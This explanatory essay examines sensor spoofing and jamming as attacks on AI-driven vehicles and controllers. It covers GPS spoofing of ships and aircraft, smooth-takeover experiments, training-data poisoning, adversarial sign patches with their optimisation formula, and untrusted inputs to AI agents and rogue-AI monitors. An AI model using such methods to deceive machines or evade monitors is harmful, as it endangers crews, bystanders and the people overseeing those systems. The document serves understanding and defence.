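# Sensor inputs as an attack surface for AI systems that act in the physical world

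## Why can secure software still be deceived through its sensors?

An AI system that acts in the physical world, such as a self-driving car, a warehouse robot, a drone or the controller of a chemical plant, depends on sensors. Sensors turn physical quantities (light, sound, radio waves, heat, motion) into readings that a computer can use. They include cameras, thermometers, pressure gauges, satellite-navigation receivers and lidars, which measure distance by timing the return of their own laser pulses. An attacker can spoof a sensor, making it produce a plausible but false reading, or jam it, overwhelming it so that it produces nothing useful.

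An attacker can deceive a device through its sensors without exploiting a flaw in its software. For example, someone can turn off the heating in a cold house by aiming a hairdryer at the thermostat, even though the thermostat is working as its maker intended. The same weakness matters more when the device steers a truck or balances a power grid, and when nobody reviews each decision before the device acts on it.

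Evidence of how much an attacker can achieve comes from field incidents, experiments on real hardware and simulations, which support different conclusions. For example, a trick that works on recorded data may fail against a moving car. The reasoning behind the worry is more general and concerns a capable attacker who knows the defender's design, picks the time and place, and can attack several sensors at once, but has a limited budget and cannot break the laws of physics.

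### From reading to action

Engineers describe such a machine as a loop. Sensors take measurements. An estimator combines them with a model of how the machine behaves and computes the present state of things, a step called state estimation. A policy picks an action to suit that state, and actuators (motors, valves, brakes) carry it out. The world changes, and the sensors measure again. Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of sensor spoofing against robotic vehicles, call the stages perception, planning and control. Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of faults and attacks in computer-controlled machinery, writes the loop as three equations:

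$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad y_k = h(x_k, v_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(\hat{x}_k, r_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the true state at step $k$, $u_k$ is the command, $w_k$ is the disturbance to the process, $y_k$ is the sensor reading, and $v_k$ is the sensor noise. The estimate $\hat{x}_k$ comes from past readings and commands, $r_k$ is the goal, and $\pi$ is the policy. The equation for the command uses $\hat{x}_k$ rather than the true state, and the accuracy of the readings limits the accuracy of $\hat{x}_k$.

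Suppose a controller has to keep the water in a tank at 2 metres, and an attacker makes the gauge read half a metre low. The controller pumps water in until the gauge reads 2 metres, at which point the true level is 2.5 metres. In general, if the reading is $y = x + a$, where $x$ is the true level and $a$ is the attacker's offset, a good controller drives the reading to the target $r$ and the true level to $r - a$. A better controller reaches the wrong level sooner and holds it more precisely.

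### The argument

1. Lasting control of a physical process needs feedback, because disturbances that nobody measures pile up.
2. Feedback reaches the computer through a channel (light, radio, sound, heat, a wire) that other people can also reach.
3. A sensor responds to the stimulus that arrives at it and not to the cause of that stimulus.
4. A proof about software covers what the software does with its inputs. It does not cover whether the inputs are true.
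5. An attacker who can produce the right stimulus can therefore give flawless software a false estimate, and making the software still more correct will not prevent it.

These premises are not equally strong. The premise that a sensor responds to a stimulus and not to its cause is true almost by definition. Two different states of the world, $x$ and $x'$, can produce the same reading, and the reading alone can't distinguish them. The premise that other people can reach the channel is a matter of degree, and exposure increases with how open the channel is. A temperature probe welded inside a steel vessel behind a guarded fence is hard to reach, while a satellite-navigation receiver has to sit under the open sky.

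Software might still detect a false reading by comparing it with other readings or with the laws of motion. But that requires more evidence about the world, which correctness alone does not supply.

### Why a machine cannot just stop listening

Some processes run without feedback. A cheap toaster heats for a set time and never measures the bread. This works because the run is short, slices vary little, and a person inspects the result. The same approach fails over time for a machine that has to stay in one place while small random pushes act on it and nothing brings it back. If the pushes are independent, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and nothing measures their effect, then after $n$ pushes the position error has variance $n\sigma^2$. The typical error grows with the square root of time, and software can't reduce it because it receives no information about the pushes.

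Inertial navigation depends on the outside world about as little as any system does. Accelerometers and gyroscopes inside the vehicle measure its acceleration and rotation, and a computer adds these up from a known starting point to get speed, heading and position. The estimates drift because each one inherits the errors of the one before. *Strapdown Inertial Navigation Technology*, a textbook, gives one nautical mile (1.85 km) per hour as the typical class for a commercial aircraft's unit. Wheeler, Chamoun and colleagues (2022), in *Analytic Method for Estimating Aircraft Fix Displacement from Gyroscope's Allan-Deviation Parameters*, derive the same figure from a US Federal Aviation Administration requirement. On many ocean routes, position error must stay below 10 nautical miles with 95 per cent confidence, which works out to one nautical mile per hour over a ten-hour flight.

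A very small angular error can produce a position error of that size. A nautical mile is a sixtieth of a degree of arc on the Earth's surface, so a gyroscope whose accumulated angle is wrong by about 0.016 degrees misplaces the aircraft by a nautical mile. Navigation-grade gyroscopes are usually expected to drift less than 0.01 degrees an hour, and a steady drift at that limit would by itself add 0.6 nautical miles of error every hour. Rapid noise adds error more slowly because, as Wheeler and colleagues show, it partly cancels. The variance of the angle grows as $N^2t$, where $N$ is the noise amplitude and $t$ the time, so the spread grows only as $\sqrt{t}$.

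The Schuler effect partly limits this drift. Inside GNSS's *Inertial Error Propagation* explains that the inertial unit's correction for gravity feeds back on the error and turns steady growth into a slow oscillation with a period of about 84 minutes. This limits horizontal error in high-quality units, but cheap ones have drifted too far before it helps. Wheeler and colleagues describe a narrower benefit, saying the effect can limit errors from the accelerometers but not those from the gyroscopes, so the gyroscopes determine how well the unit performs on a long flight.

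An airliner in mid-ocean can navigate without outside signals for an hour and still estimate its position to within about a mile. That is accurate enough for mid-ocean but not for finding a runway. A small drone with cheaper gyroscopes can navigate this way for much less time. The time available depends on the instruments and on how much error the task can tolerate. Navigating without outside signals also doesn't rule out deception, because gyroscopes are sensors too. Bulusu describes an attack in which a single tone makes a drone's gyroscope resonate and report a false rate of rotation, which can destabilise the aircraft.

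### A software exploit and a false belief

Suppose a receiver passes on a message that is longer than the program expects, and the program copies it into memory without checking its length. The excess overwrites adjacent memory, and an attacker who chooses it carefully can run his own instructions. This attack depends on malformed input and a bug in the program, so fixing the bug stops it permanently.

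Such code exists. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart, and its developers have a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. In a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues put seL4 on the mission computers of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter (*A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*). They also rewrote flight software in a language that rules out the memory errors just described, and gave a team of professional attackers the design documents, source code and binaries. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a February 2017 flight in which the helicopter flew a course around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, without its safety pilot touching the controls. In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF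 CON, a hacker convention, and invited the audience to attack it. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's developers, reported on the project's mailing list that the hackers failed completely. This is the developers' own account of one event, but the proofs would lead one to expect that result.

Now suppose that the receiver passes on a well-formed message containing a false position. The message does not overwrite any memory. The estimator weighs the position against the motion model and produces the estimate that its specification calls for. The software then acts on a false estimate even though its code is correct.

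For the DARPA quadcopter, Cofer and colleagues generated even the state estimator as memory-safe code. The estimator is an extended Kalman filter, a standard method of blending noisy readings with a model of motion. A full proof about such a filter would show that, for every input $y$, the output is what the specification prescribes for $y$. A forged $y$ is one of those inputs, so the theorem would still hold during an attack.

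The people who write the proofs acknowledge this limit. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists among the assumptions that the hardware works and that nobody has tampered with it, and adds that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain for other methods to check. Cofer and colleagues assumed that any command from an authorised user is legitimate, and asked whether messages were well formed and properly encrypted. They also conceded that an attacker can always jam the link, because nobody can block access to the radio spectrum. Bulusu writes that monitoring a program to keep it on its proper path of execution does not prevent physical spoofing of its sensors.

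### Four routes to a false belief

An attacker can alter the scene that a sensor records. A scarecrow fools birds this way. They accurately see a coat on a pole, but wrongly infer that a person is standing there. A sticker on a road sign works the same way on a car. The camera accurately records the altered sign, so encryption won't prevent the mistake and inspecting the camera will find nothing wrong.

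The attacker can also forge the stimulus and leave the scene alone, for example by playing a recording of the owner's voice to a phone that obeys spoken commands. Other examples are counterfeit satellite-navigation signals and laser pulses that make a lidar register an obstacle on an empty road. The distinction between an altered scene and a forged stimulus is not always clear, since an image projected onto a road is real light on a real surface. But it matters for defence, because a forger has to imitate a signal that may carry marks that are hard to imitate, while a scene carries no such marks.

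A seller who winds back the odometer of a used car has compromised the sensor itself. In industrial equipment, the weak point is often the data link between sensor and computer. Bulusu cites Modbus, an old industrial protocol, where an attacker can replay recorded messages as if they were new sensor updates. Of all the routes, this one is most like ordinary hacking, and ordinary security measures help most against it.

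The remaining route is poisoning, which means corrupting the data a system learns from so that it later misinterprets accurate readings. Spammers poison a mail filter when they open accounts and mark their own messages as "not spam". The tampering is over by the time the harm occurs, so a driving system trained on wrongly labelled pictures can misread a real sign even with a clean lens and an intact cable.

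### The argument as applied to AI

In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, Raghavan and Schneier (2025) apply the OODA loop to AI agents, programs in which a language model uses tools repeatedly to reach a goal. The loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is US Air Force colonel John Boyd's description of how fighter pilots make decisions. Raghavan and Schneier write that analysis of the loop traditionally assumed trusted inputs, an assumption that fails for agents that read the open internet. They list sensor spoofing as a risk of observing and poisoned training data as a risk of orienting. They argue that an AI can interpret its inputs accurately and produce the matching output, yet still be completely corrupt. They also write that a faster loop leaves less time to check inputs, which applies well to machines too.

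The essay is mainly about text, and it trusts physical sensors too much. It argues that physics protected Boyd's pilots, because a radar observation authenticated itself and tampering required physical access, whereas "semantic observations have no physics". Yet the same passage counts stealth and jamming among the most successful attacks on such systems. Stealth illustrates the gap between stimulus and cause. The weak echo from a stealth aircraft obeys physics, and the error lies in taking it for an empty sky. Physics makes deception harder, since the attacker has to be in range with the right equipment at the right moment, but it does not authenticate what the sensor receives.

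Clive Robinson, a reader, went much further in the comments on Schneier's blog. He invoked Descartes's deceiving demon and argued that nobody can ever guarantee the accuracy of what an AI receives from any sensor. He is right that certainty is impossible, but that is equally true for people. Another commenter pointed out that shops and hospitals are dependable even though they run on unreliable humans. Designers need to know how much a given deception costs and how often it would succeed, and they can't learn either from the demon argument.

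Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, imagined a much more secure internet with a network of devices that would shut down any infrastructure appearing to run rogue AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked in response whether "way more secure" meant "formally unhackable", even against faults in the memory chips. Another commenter answered that effectively unhackable machines are possible today if they use special-purpose hardware, run only code that nobody can modify, and have redundant parts and "exceptionally limited I/O" (very few inputs and outputs). The reply was that a monitor for rogue AI could not limit its inputs this way, because it has to take in a great deal from the world.

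Both sides had software exploits in mind, and there the advocate of small closed machines has a good case. Narrow inputs protect a machine much less against deception. A thermostat takes in a single number and may well be impossible to hack, but anyone with a hairdryer can make it register the wrong room temperature. Similarly, a monitor can miss a rogue program because its traffic looks ordinary, even if nobody has broken into the monitor.

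Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that even with complete rules for physics, chemistry and biology, software would struggle to get models and data accurate enough to yield strong guarantees about AI in the real world. This difficulty exists even when nobody tries to falsify the data. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, considers a more speculative scenario in which an AI's goals refer to whatever causes its sense data, such as the programmers who type the keystrokes it receives. A distant superintelligence could simulate many copies of that AI, so that the AI could no longer tell whether programmers or a simulator caused the keystrokes. No evidence bears on this scenario, but it relies on the same premise as the hairdryer example, that a sensor reading alone does not show what caused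 it.

### A false belief is not control of the machine

An attacker who exploits a bug can issue any command the hardware will accept, but one who feeds in false readings can only cause commands of the form $\pi(\hat{x}, r)$, which correct software would issue in some situation. This attacker also has to guess how the estimator will weigh the false readings against the rest, and the machine's mass and speed limit what any command can achieve. Many faults never become failures. In Bulusu's terms, a fault is a deviation in a signal, an error is the resulting deviation in the estimated state, and a failure occurs only when errors spread far enough to violate a condition on which safety or the mission depends.

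This is the strongest objection to the argument, and only attacks that change the vehicle's behaviour answer it. Xu and colleagues distinguish these from attacks that fool one perception function. They counted 103 possible combinations of sensor, function and resulting action, of which earlier work had demonstrated 26. They judged most of the other 77 easy to realise with known techniques, and for the rest they built prototypes that ran on recorded driving data and in a simulator. These results indicate what might be possible, but they are much weaker evidence than an attack that made a real car leave the road.

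Still, correct software will do many different things depending on the situation. It will brake hard on a motorway to avoid an obstacle, which can cause a collision if the obstacle does not exist. A drone may land at once when its position reading puts it inside a no-fly zone, so an attacker who falsifies the reading can use this safety rule to ground it. Small errors can also add up. Xu and colleagues cite an attack that shifts a vehicle's satellite position reading slightly and continuously until the vehicle arrives at the wrong destination, which in practice is little different from taking over the steering.

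An attacker's gain therefore depends on the policy as much as on the sensor. Designers can reduce it by removing dangerous commands, for instance with a pump too weak to overfill its tank or a relief valve that is pushed open by the pressure itself, without a gauge reading. This works where some action is safe in every state. A car on a busy road has no such action. It should stop for a child ahead but not when a truck is close behind, and it needs a sensor to distinguish these situations.

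## What has GPS spoofing done to ships, aircraft and drones?

Most of the field evidence on spoofing comes from satellite navigation. Ships and airliners broadcast the positions their receivers compute, so outsiders can see when those positions are clearly wrong. GPS, the American system, is the best known of several global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), and people in shipping and aviation often use "GPS" to mean any of them.

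### From signal delays to a position

Each satellite broadcasts the time and the details of its own orbit. The receiver notes when the signal arrives, works out how long the journey took, and multiplies by the speed of light to get a distance. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a timing error of one microsecond makes the distance wrong by about 300 metres. The receiver's own clock is cheap and usually off by more than that, so the receiver treats its clock error as one more unknown. For satellite $i$ the measured distance is

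$$\rho_i = \lVert p - s_i \rVert + c\,b$$

where $p$ is the receiver's position, $s_i$ is the satellite's position, $c$ is the speed of light and $b$ is the clock error. A position has three coordinates and the clock error makes four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. The solution includes the exact time, which is why phone networks and power grids use GPS receivers as clocks.

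Suppose one transmitter imitates all the satellites at once, with delays that fit a false position $q$. A ship at distance $d$ from the transmitter receives every imitation signal late by the same amount, $d/c$. The ship's receiver treats this shared delay as clock error, so it computes the position $q$ whatever the value of $d$. Ships 5 and 30 kilometres away would both compute $q$, but their clocks would differ by about 83 microseconds. The measured distances are also consistent with one another, so a receiver that checks for consistency detects no error.

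GPS signals are very faint after travelling some 20,000 kilometres, so overpowering them takes little equipment. Jacobs, in *GPS is getting jammed in the Strait of Hormuz*, compares their strength to a 20-watt light bulb spread across the Earth. That is about $4 \times 10^{-14}$ watts per square metre. A one-watt transmitter ten kilometres away, with nothing in between, delivers about 20,000 times as much. The ordinary civilian signal also carries no proof of its origin. Its format is public, and as Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) point out in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, it usually has no encryption or authentication, although some satellites now sign part of what they send.

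### Jumps and smooth takeovers

A crude spoofer sends strong signals that don't match the ones the receiver is tracking. The receiver loses the satellite signals, searches again and locks onto the fake ones. The computed position then jumps, often by many kilometres, and a mariner may see the ship's symbol at an airport. Even a very simple program could detect this, because the jump implies a speed, such as 100 knots, that a container ship can't reach.

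In a smooth takeover, the imitation signals at first match the real ones in content and timing, so the computed position stays correct. The attacker gradually makes the imitation signals stronger than the real ones, and only then lets their timing drift. The navigator sees no jump and no loss of signal. But the attacker has to know the position and motion of the victim's antenna much more accurately than to within 300 metres, the distance a signal travels in a microsecond. An attacker might manage that against one ship, though it is much harder against a strait full of ships, because signals timed to match at one antenna arrive mistimed at the next.

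Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated smooth takeovers on real vehicles, with the owners' consent. In June 2012, at White Sands in New Mexico, they spoofed a small unmanned helicopter while it hovered. The false signals indicated that it was climbing, so its autopilot made it descend, and a safety pilot had to step in to prevent a crash. In 2013 they boarded the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht crossing the Mediterranean, and slowly shifted its computed position to one side. The crew saw on the chart that the yacht was drifting off its planned route and steered back. Each correction took the real yacht further off course while the chart showed it back on track, and no alarm sounded. *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* (Bhatti and Humphreys, 2017) describes the yacht experiment.

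The yacht failed in the same way as the water tank with the faulty gauge. The experimenters stood on deck with their transmitter, close to the antennas. An attack from another vessel would be harder, but the test did not show how much harder.

### Counting spoofed ships

For years nobody knew how common GPS spoofing was at sea. Raymaker and her colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tried to measure it using the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio beacon that larger merchant ships and all passenger ships must carry. The beacon broadcasts the ship's identity, speed and GPS position, so a spoofed ship broadcasts a false position. The researchers used a commercial feed of AIS data from satellites and ground stations, covering more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025.

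They first looked for impossible motion, one ship at a time. A Kalman filter predicted each ship's next position, assuming constant speed and heading. A report failed if it lay more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, put the ship on land, or implied a speed above 60 knots. Fast patrol boats sprint at 35 to 45 knots, and container ships are much slower. An episode began when at least 70 per cent of the reports in a half-hour window failed, and ended after two hours without a failure. The rules identified 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, totalling 31,328 hours. The median episode lasted 40 minutes. A little over half of the flagged ships had only one episode, and about 8 per cent had twenty or more.

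A broken transponder can also produce an impossible track, and so can a captain who falsifies his own position. The researchers therefore looked for many ships going wrong together. For each episode they drew a line from the last good position before it to the first good position after it, and searched for places where lines from different ships crossed. They grouped crossings within 50 kilometres of one another, a distance they took from the reach of a transmitter near the ground. With antenna heights $h_t$ and $h_r$ in metres, the line-of-sight distance in kilometres is

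$$d \approx 4.12\left(\sqrt{h_t} + \sqrt{h_r}\right)$$

which gives 26 to 64 kilometres for a transmitter 10 to 100 metres up and a ship's antenna 10 to 30 metres above the water.

This left 31 persistent zones. The false tracks were mainly straight lines in 14 of them, circles in 11, and irregular in five. In the last zone, off Gaza, ships in different parts of the eastern Mediterranean all appeared to be at Queen Alia International Airport in Jordan, as one would expect if a single transmitter imitated every satellite for one false position. Interference was most widespread in the Black Sea, where it affected 902 ships by the strict criteria and 2,297 by loose ones that count any single failed report.

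Raymaker and colleagues then graded the evidence. They call 13 zones corroborated because the tracks look like spoofing and outside reports or earlier documented incidents support this. Another nine zones show a strong pattern but have no outside confirmation, and the evidence for nine more is only suggestive. Their headline figure of at least 22 zones with strong evidence combines the first two groups.

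The figure of 13 is safer. The researchers agreed the grades among themselves and knew which zone they were grading. They placed the zone off Norway among the strong cases, although it has irregular tracks and a single short burst of activity. The Gulf of Mexico is also puzzling, because the reported positions of almost 200 ships there jumped in step on 31 December 2024, the same day as a sharp peak in the Canary Islands zone, and one local transmitter could not have caused both. Public data from NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, show the same jumps in the Gulf, so they were not an error in the commercial feed.

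The evidence that the zones exist is stronger than the evidence for their grading. Raymaker and colleagues still found all 31 when they varied the 5-kilometre threshold between 2 and 10 kilometres. They found fewer under stricter persistence rules, and only 17 when 90 per cent of the reports in a window had to fail. They also ran the method on 22 of the busiest ports, none with reported spoofing, and it flagged fewer than 1 per cent of ships in each. But nobody has an independent record of which ships were spoofed, and the paper's reviewers complained that the method's rates of false alarms and missed cases are unknown.

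The method by design does not detect displacements under 5 kilometres, episodes under half an hour, or interference with one ship alone. It would have missed the yacht experiment, and it would miss any smooth attack on a single tanker. AIS records the position that a receiver computed, not the signal that reached the antenna, so researchers cannot use the data to locate a transmitter or identify its operator.

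### The *MSC Antonia*

Raymaker and colleagues treat the grounding of the *MSC Antonia* as the leading example of what spoofing can do to a ship. The 304-metre container ship was sailing from Sudan to Jeddah in Saudi Arabia on 10 May 2025 when it ran aground near the Eliza Shoals. Nobody was hurt, but the ship was stuck for more than five weeks and the costs ran to millions of dollars.

There is strong evidence that the MSC *Antonia*'s receiver gave false positions. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reports that UKMTO, a British naval office that advises merchant ships, had warned the day before the grounding of interference lasting several hours in the Red Sea. *Spoofing grounding* (Maritime Risk International, 2025) describes large jumps in the ship's AIS record, including one to a point about 80 kilometres inland. The best evidence comes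 from Raymaker and colleagues, who report that several ships near Port Sudan appeared on a false straight track in January 2025. Its latitude matches that of the *Antonia*'s false track in May to the fifth decimal place of a degree, or about one metre. Unrelated faults on different ships are unlikely to match this closely months apart, so someone was probably running the same equipment with the same settings.

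It is less certain that the false positions caused the grounding. The main attributions come from firms that analyse tracking data, which do not record what the officers on the bridge were looking at. Schuler's article reports the conclusion of one such firm, Pole Star Global, whose vice president blamed "jamming" but described fake signals, which is spoofing. The trade press often confuses the two terms, which makes its statistics hard to interpret. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that the ship's operator had not publicly confirmed the cause. BIMCO, a shipping association, writes only that a container ship "allegedly" ran aground after spoofing. Raymaker and colleagues support their own attribution by citing Shipwreck Log's *MSC Antonia*, which describes the cause as under investigation. No official report seems to have appeared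 since.

The interference also continued after the accident. MSCIO (2025), a European naval information centre, logged further interference in the Red Sea on 22 May, and Lloyd's List found the *Antonia*'s own data free of interference only from 19 June. Schuler cites a count of more than 180 ships affected around the Red Sea in the first quarter of 2025, but groundings like this one remained rare, so a false position was not enough by itself to run a ship aground.

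Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* states that the crew became disoriented when the ship seemed to leap hundreds of miles south. That is plausible, and it differs from what happened on the yacht. An officer who sees such a leap knows that the reading is wrong, but he no longer has a correct one, and he is close to shoals in a ship that needs a mile or two to stop. On this account, the spoofing did its damage much as jamming would have. The spoofing very probably reached the ship and probably contributed to the grounding, but how far the crew acted on the false positions remains unknown.

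### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Ships in the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, were reporting stronger GPS interference even before the war of 2026, according to a 5 February note from the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026), which issues security advice to merchant ships. Raymaker and colleagues had already found a persistent zone of interference there in their data from the previous winter. They take this as a sign that such monitoring could give early warning, but a single zone, out of 31, that later got much worse is weak evidence for a forecasting method.

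The number of affected ships climbed quickly after the war began on 28 February. Windward, which sells analysis of ship movements, reported more than 1,100 within 24 hours, some of which appeared to be at airports and a nuclear power plant. Windward's *GPS Jamming Rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf* puts the figure for 7 March above 1,650. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) describes false tracks in which ships off the United Arab Emirates seemed to sail towards the strait in long straight lines. JMIC (2026) reported more than 600 disruption events in a day in an advisory of 11 March.

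GPS spoofing also misleads crews whose own receivers work. *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), from Humphreys's Radionavigation Laboratory in Texas, explains that a single ship with an experienced crew might navigate the strait by eye. But every spoofed ship broadcasts its false position over AIS, and other ships' charts display it. The strait is 21 miles wide at its narrowest, and crews can no longer rely on their charts to show where the other ships are.

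JMIC counted only five tanker transits of the strait between 4 and 10 March. Missiles and drones were hitting ships at the time, so it would be wrong to attribute the low count to spoofing. The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* describes attacks on two ships within a day. JMIC also warned that its count leaves out ships that had switched off AIS or whose signals the interference had corrupted.

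The interference has continued beyond the first weeks of the war. In November, Harding (2026) reported in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* that shipping companies were retraining their crews in traditional navigation, with up to 1,000 ships a day affected. Worldwide, Windward counted 5,131 incidents a day and 124,235 different ships in the third quarter (PortNews, 2026). That is nearly fifty times the 2,663 ships in the Georgia Tech study, but the difference does not measure growth because Windward counts "jamming" incidents by its own definition, while Raymaker and colleagues counted only ships that stayed on impossible tracks for half an hour or more.

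### Aircraft, and why crews have mostly coped

The best aviation figures come from data recorded on board. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026), a risk assessment by the airlines' trade association, uses flight data pooled by airlines. That data includes about 1.5 million instances of GPS signal loss in some 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025. Latvia, which borders Russia, publishes a count of cases in its own airspace, reported in bb.lv's *GPS-помех над Латвией стало меньше, но проблема не исчезла* (2026).

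| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights (IATA) | Cases over Latvia (bb.lv) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 | no figure |
| 2022 | 30.9 | 26 |
| 2023 | 39.9 | 342 |
| 2024 | 56.1 | 820 |
| 2025 | 57.1 (provisional) | 1,276 |
| 2026, January to October | no figure | 848 |

The worldwide rate doubled in four years and then almost stopped rising. Over Latvia, there were 27.7 per cent fewer cases in the first ten months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, but still far more than in 2022.

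IATA's series counts lost signals, which can result from jamming as well as spoofing, and it misses spoofing that takes over a receiver smoothly, without any loss of signal. Figures for spoofing itself depend on crew reports. Yeni Şafak's *Türkiye aviation powerhouse, seventh largest* (2026) quotes IATA's safety director as saying that reported spoofing rose by 193 per cent between 2023 and 2025, and reported jamming by 67 per cent. Some of the rise in reported spoofing may come from pilots learning to recognise and report it. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) cites a working group's estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights in one month.

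A false GPS position can affect several aircraft systems. The flight management computer uses the position to draw the map and guide the autopilot along the route. The ground-proximity warning system compares it with a stored terrain map, so spoofing can trigger a warning to pull up when no mountain is near, and a pilot who has heard several false warnings may hesitate at a real one. The aircraft also broadcasts its GPS position to controllers and other aircraft. False GPS time can disrupt the cockpit clock and the digital messages that depend on it. Some runway approaches also rely on GPS.

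Other equipment keeps working. Inertial units still track the aircraft's position, ground beacons give bearings and distances, the radio altimeter measures height directly, and controllers can follow the aircraft on radar and talk to its pilots. Latvia's civil aviation agency cites this variety of systems in saying that the interference does not endanger flights.

The accident record fits that claim. IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents from all causes in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or one in about 760,000. In the pooled data, there was about one GPS loss for every 17 or 18 flights. If losing GPS often led to an accident, the accident rate could not be that low.

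Ships have fewer backups, and Inside GNSS observes that many crews take GPS as their main source of position without checking it against radar or landmarks. A person looking out of the window can still catch an error in time. In 2022, in a case not known to involve spoofing, the bulk carrier *Rosco Poplar* was passing through the Great Barrier Reef at night when its pilot noticed that a navigation light was showing red, the sign of a wrong approach, and ordered a turn. ATSB's *Near grounding of Rosco Poplar, off Bond Reef, Hydrographers Passage, Queensland* (2024), the official Australian investigation, found that the electronic alarm came almost immediately after his order. The ship passed less than 200 metres from the reef, where about 1,500 was normal. A smooth takeover of a ship's GPS near shore would put a crew in much the same position.

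Crews have coped because most interference has been obvious and because they had other instruments and were trained to switch to them. An automated ship or drone has those advantages only if its designers build them in. Extra instruments also help less when GPS continually corrects them, as it does the inertial units on many aircraft, because if the false position drifts slowly enough, the combined estimate can drift with it.

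### Bystanders and chosen victims

Most of the ships and airliners in these statistics were probably not the target. The clearest case is the spoofing off Gaza, which made ships appear to be at an airport in Jordan. No mariner would believe that position, so it makes more sense as a measure against drones, many of which have software that forbids flight near airports, and against weapons that steer by satellite. Raymaker and colleagues found that peaks in this interference coincided with escalations in the Gaza war, and they suspect air defences. They are right to present this as a hypothesis, because in a war with frequent strikes some peaks would coincide with fighting by chance.

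Several governments may be spoofing GPS around Hormuz to defend themselves. The Insider's analysts suspect the United Arab Emirates and Qatar as well as Iran, but according to Jacobs, neither Iran nor any foreign military had acknowledged responsibility. In the Black Sea, the cruise ship *Astoria Grande* repeatedly appeared to sail in circles off Sochi, though its route had nothing to do with the war.

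GPS interference can also affect bystanders in peacetime. Late on 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, reported GPS outages, and aircraft nearby had similar trouble. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) traces the event to a probable US test at the Point Mugu range. One container ship's reported speed briefly passed 100 knots. The effects covered more than 100 miles and lasted under an hour. The weather was clear, and every ship reached port safely.

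Some sanctioned tankers falsify their own positions. The tanker *Hyperion*, which carried Russian oil, appeared at false positions inland near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route reported normally. Its crew presumably knew where they were, and the false reports were meant to deceive regulators and insurers who track ships remotely. Raymaker and colleagues count between 16 and 215 sanctioned ships that probably did this, depending on how strict the test is. Anyone who trains software to monitor shipping from AIS data has to expect it to contain false positions.

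Documented attacks on one chosen vessel are much rarer. Raymaker and colleagues cite a 2019 press report that Iran had "likely" spoofed a British tanker it seized, but this is only a suspicion. Such attacks may really be rare, because a smooth takeover requires detailed knowledge of the target, and a state that wants to stop a tanker can send gunboats instead. But wide-area tracking would not detect such an attack, and a crew that noticed nothing would not report it, so the number of documented cases is a poor guide to how often they happen. The Texas experiments remain the clearest evidence of what a careful attacker could do to a single vehicle.

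Interference is also changing the drones it targets. Federico Mantellassi of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, interviewed in *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* (Gaur, 2026), calls jamming and spoofing one of the key justifications for putting AI into weapons. A drone that has lost both its satellite position and the radio link to its operator has to navigate by itself, and sometimes selects its own targets. It then depends on its other sensors, such as cameras.

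## How have cameras, lidar and radar been deceived?

A machine that loses satellite navigation must rely more on the sensors that observe its surroundings. Cameras record ambient light, while lidar and radar emit light or radio waves and time the echoes. Unlike ships, which broadcast their GPS positions, cars do not broadcast what their sensors detect, so outsiders cannot spot a deceived car from a distance. Almost all the evidence comes from researchers who attacked their own equipment. In *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on such attacks and the defences against them, and traced how the effects of each attack might pass from the sensor to the vehicle's motion.

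### Altered signs, patches and stray light

A camera-guided car identifies objects with a neural network that has learned from labelled pictures. The network can respond to patterns that mean nothing to a person, so an attacker can search for a printed pattern, or patch, that makes it give a wrong answer. A patch that works from one spot often fails as the car approaches, because its apparent size, angle and lighting change. Attackers therefore optimise the patch over many simulated views at once:

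$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the network, $x$ is the picture of the sign, $y$ is the correct label and $\delta$ is the patch. $L$ measures how wrong the network's answer is, and the average is taken over random changes of view $t$. Zhang, Luo and colleagues credit this method with making attacks on moving vehicles possible. They still consider such attacks hard, because the attacker prints the patch in advance and cannot adjust it as the view changes.

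Simple alterations have also worked on production cars. In 2020 researchers at the security company McAfee stuck a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign, lengthening the middle bar of the 3. The camera system in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85 mph, and the car's cruise control began to speed up until the driver braked. A newer version of the same supplier's camera did not misread the sign.

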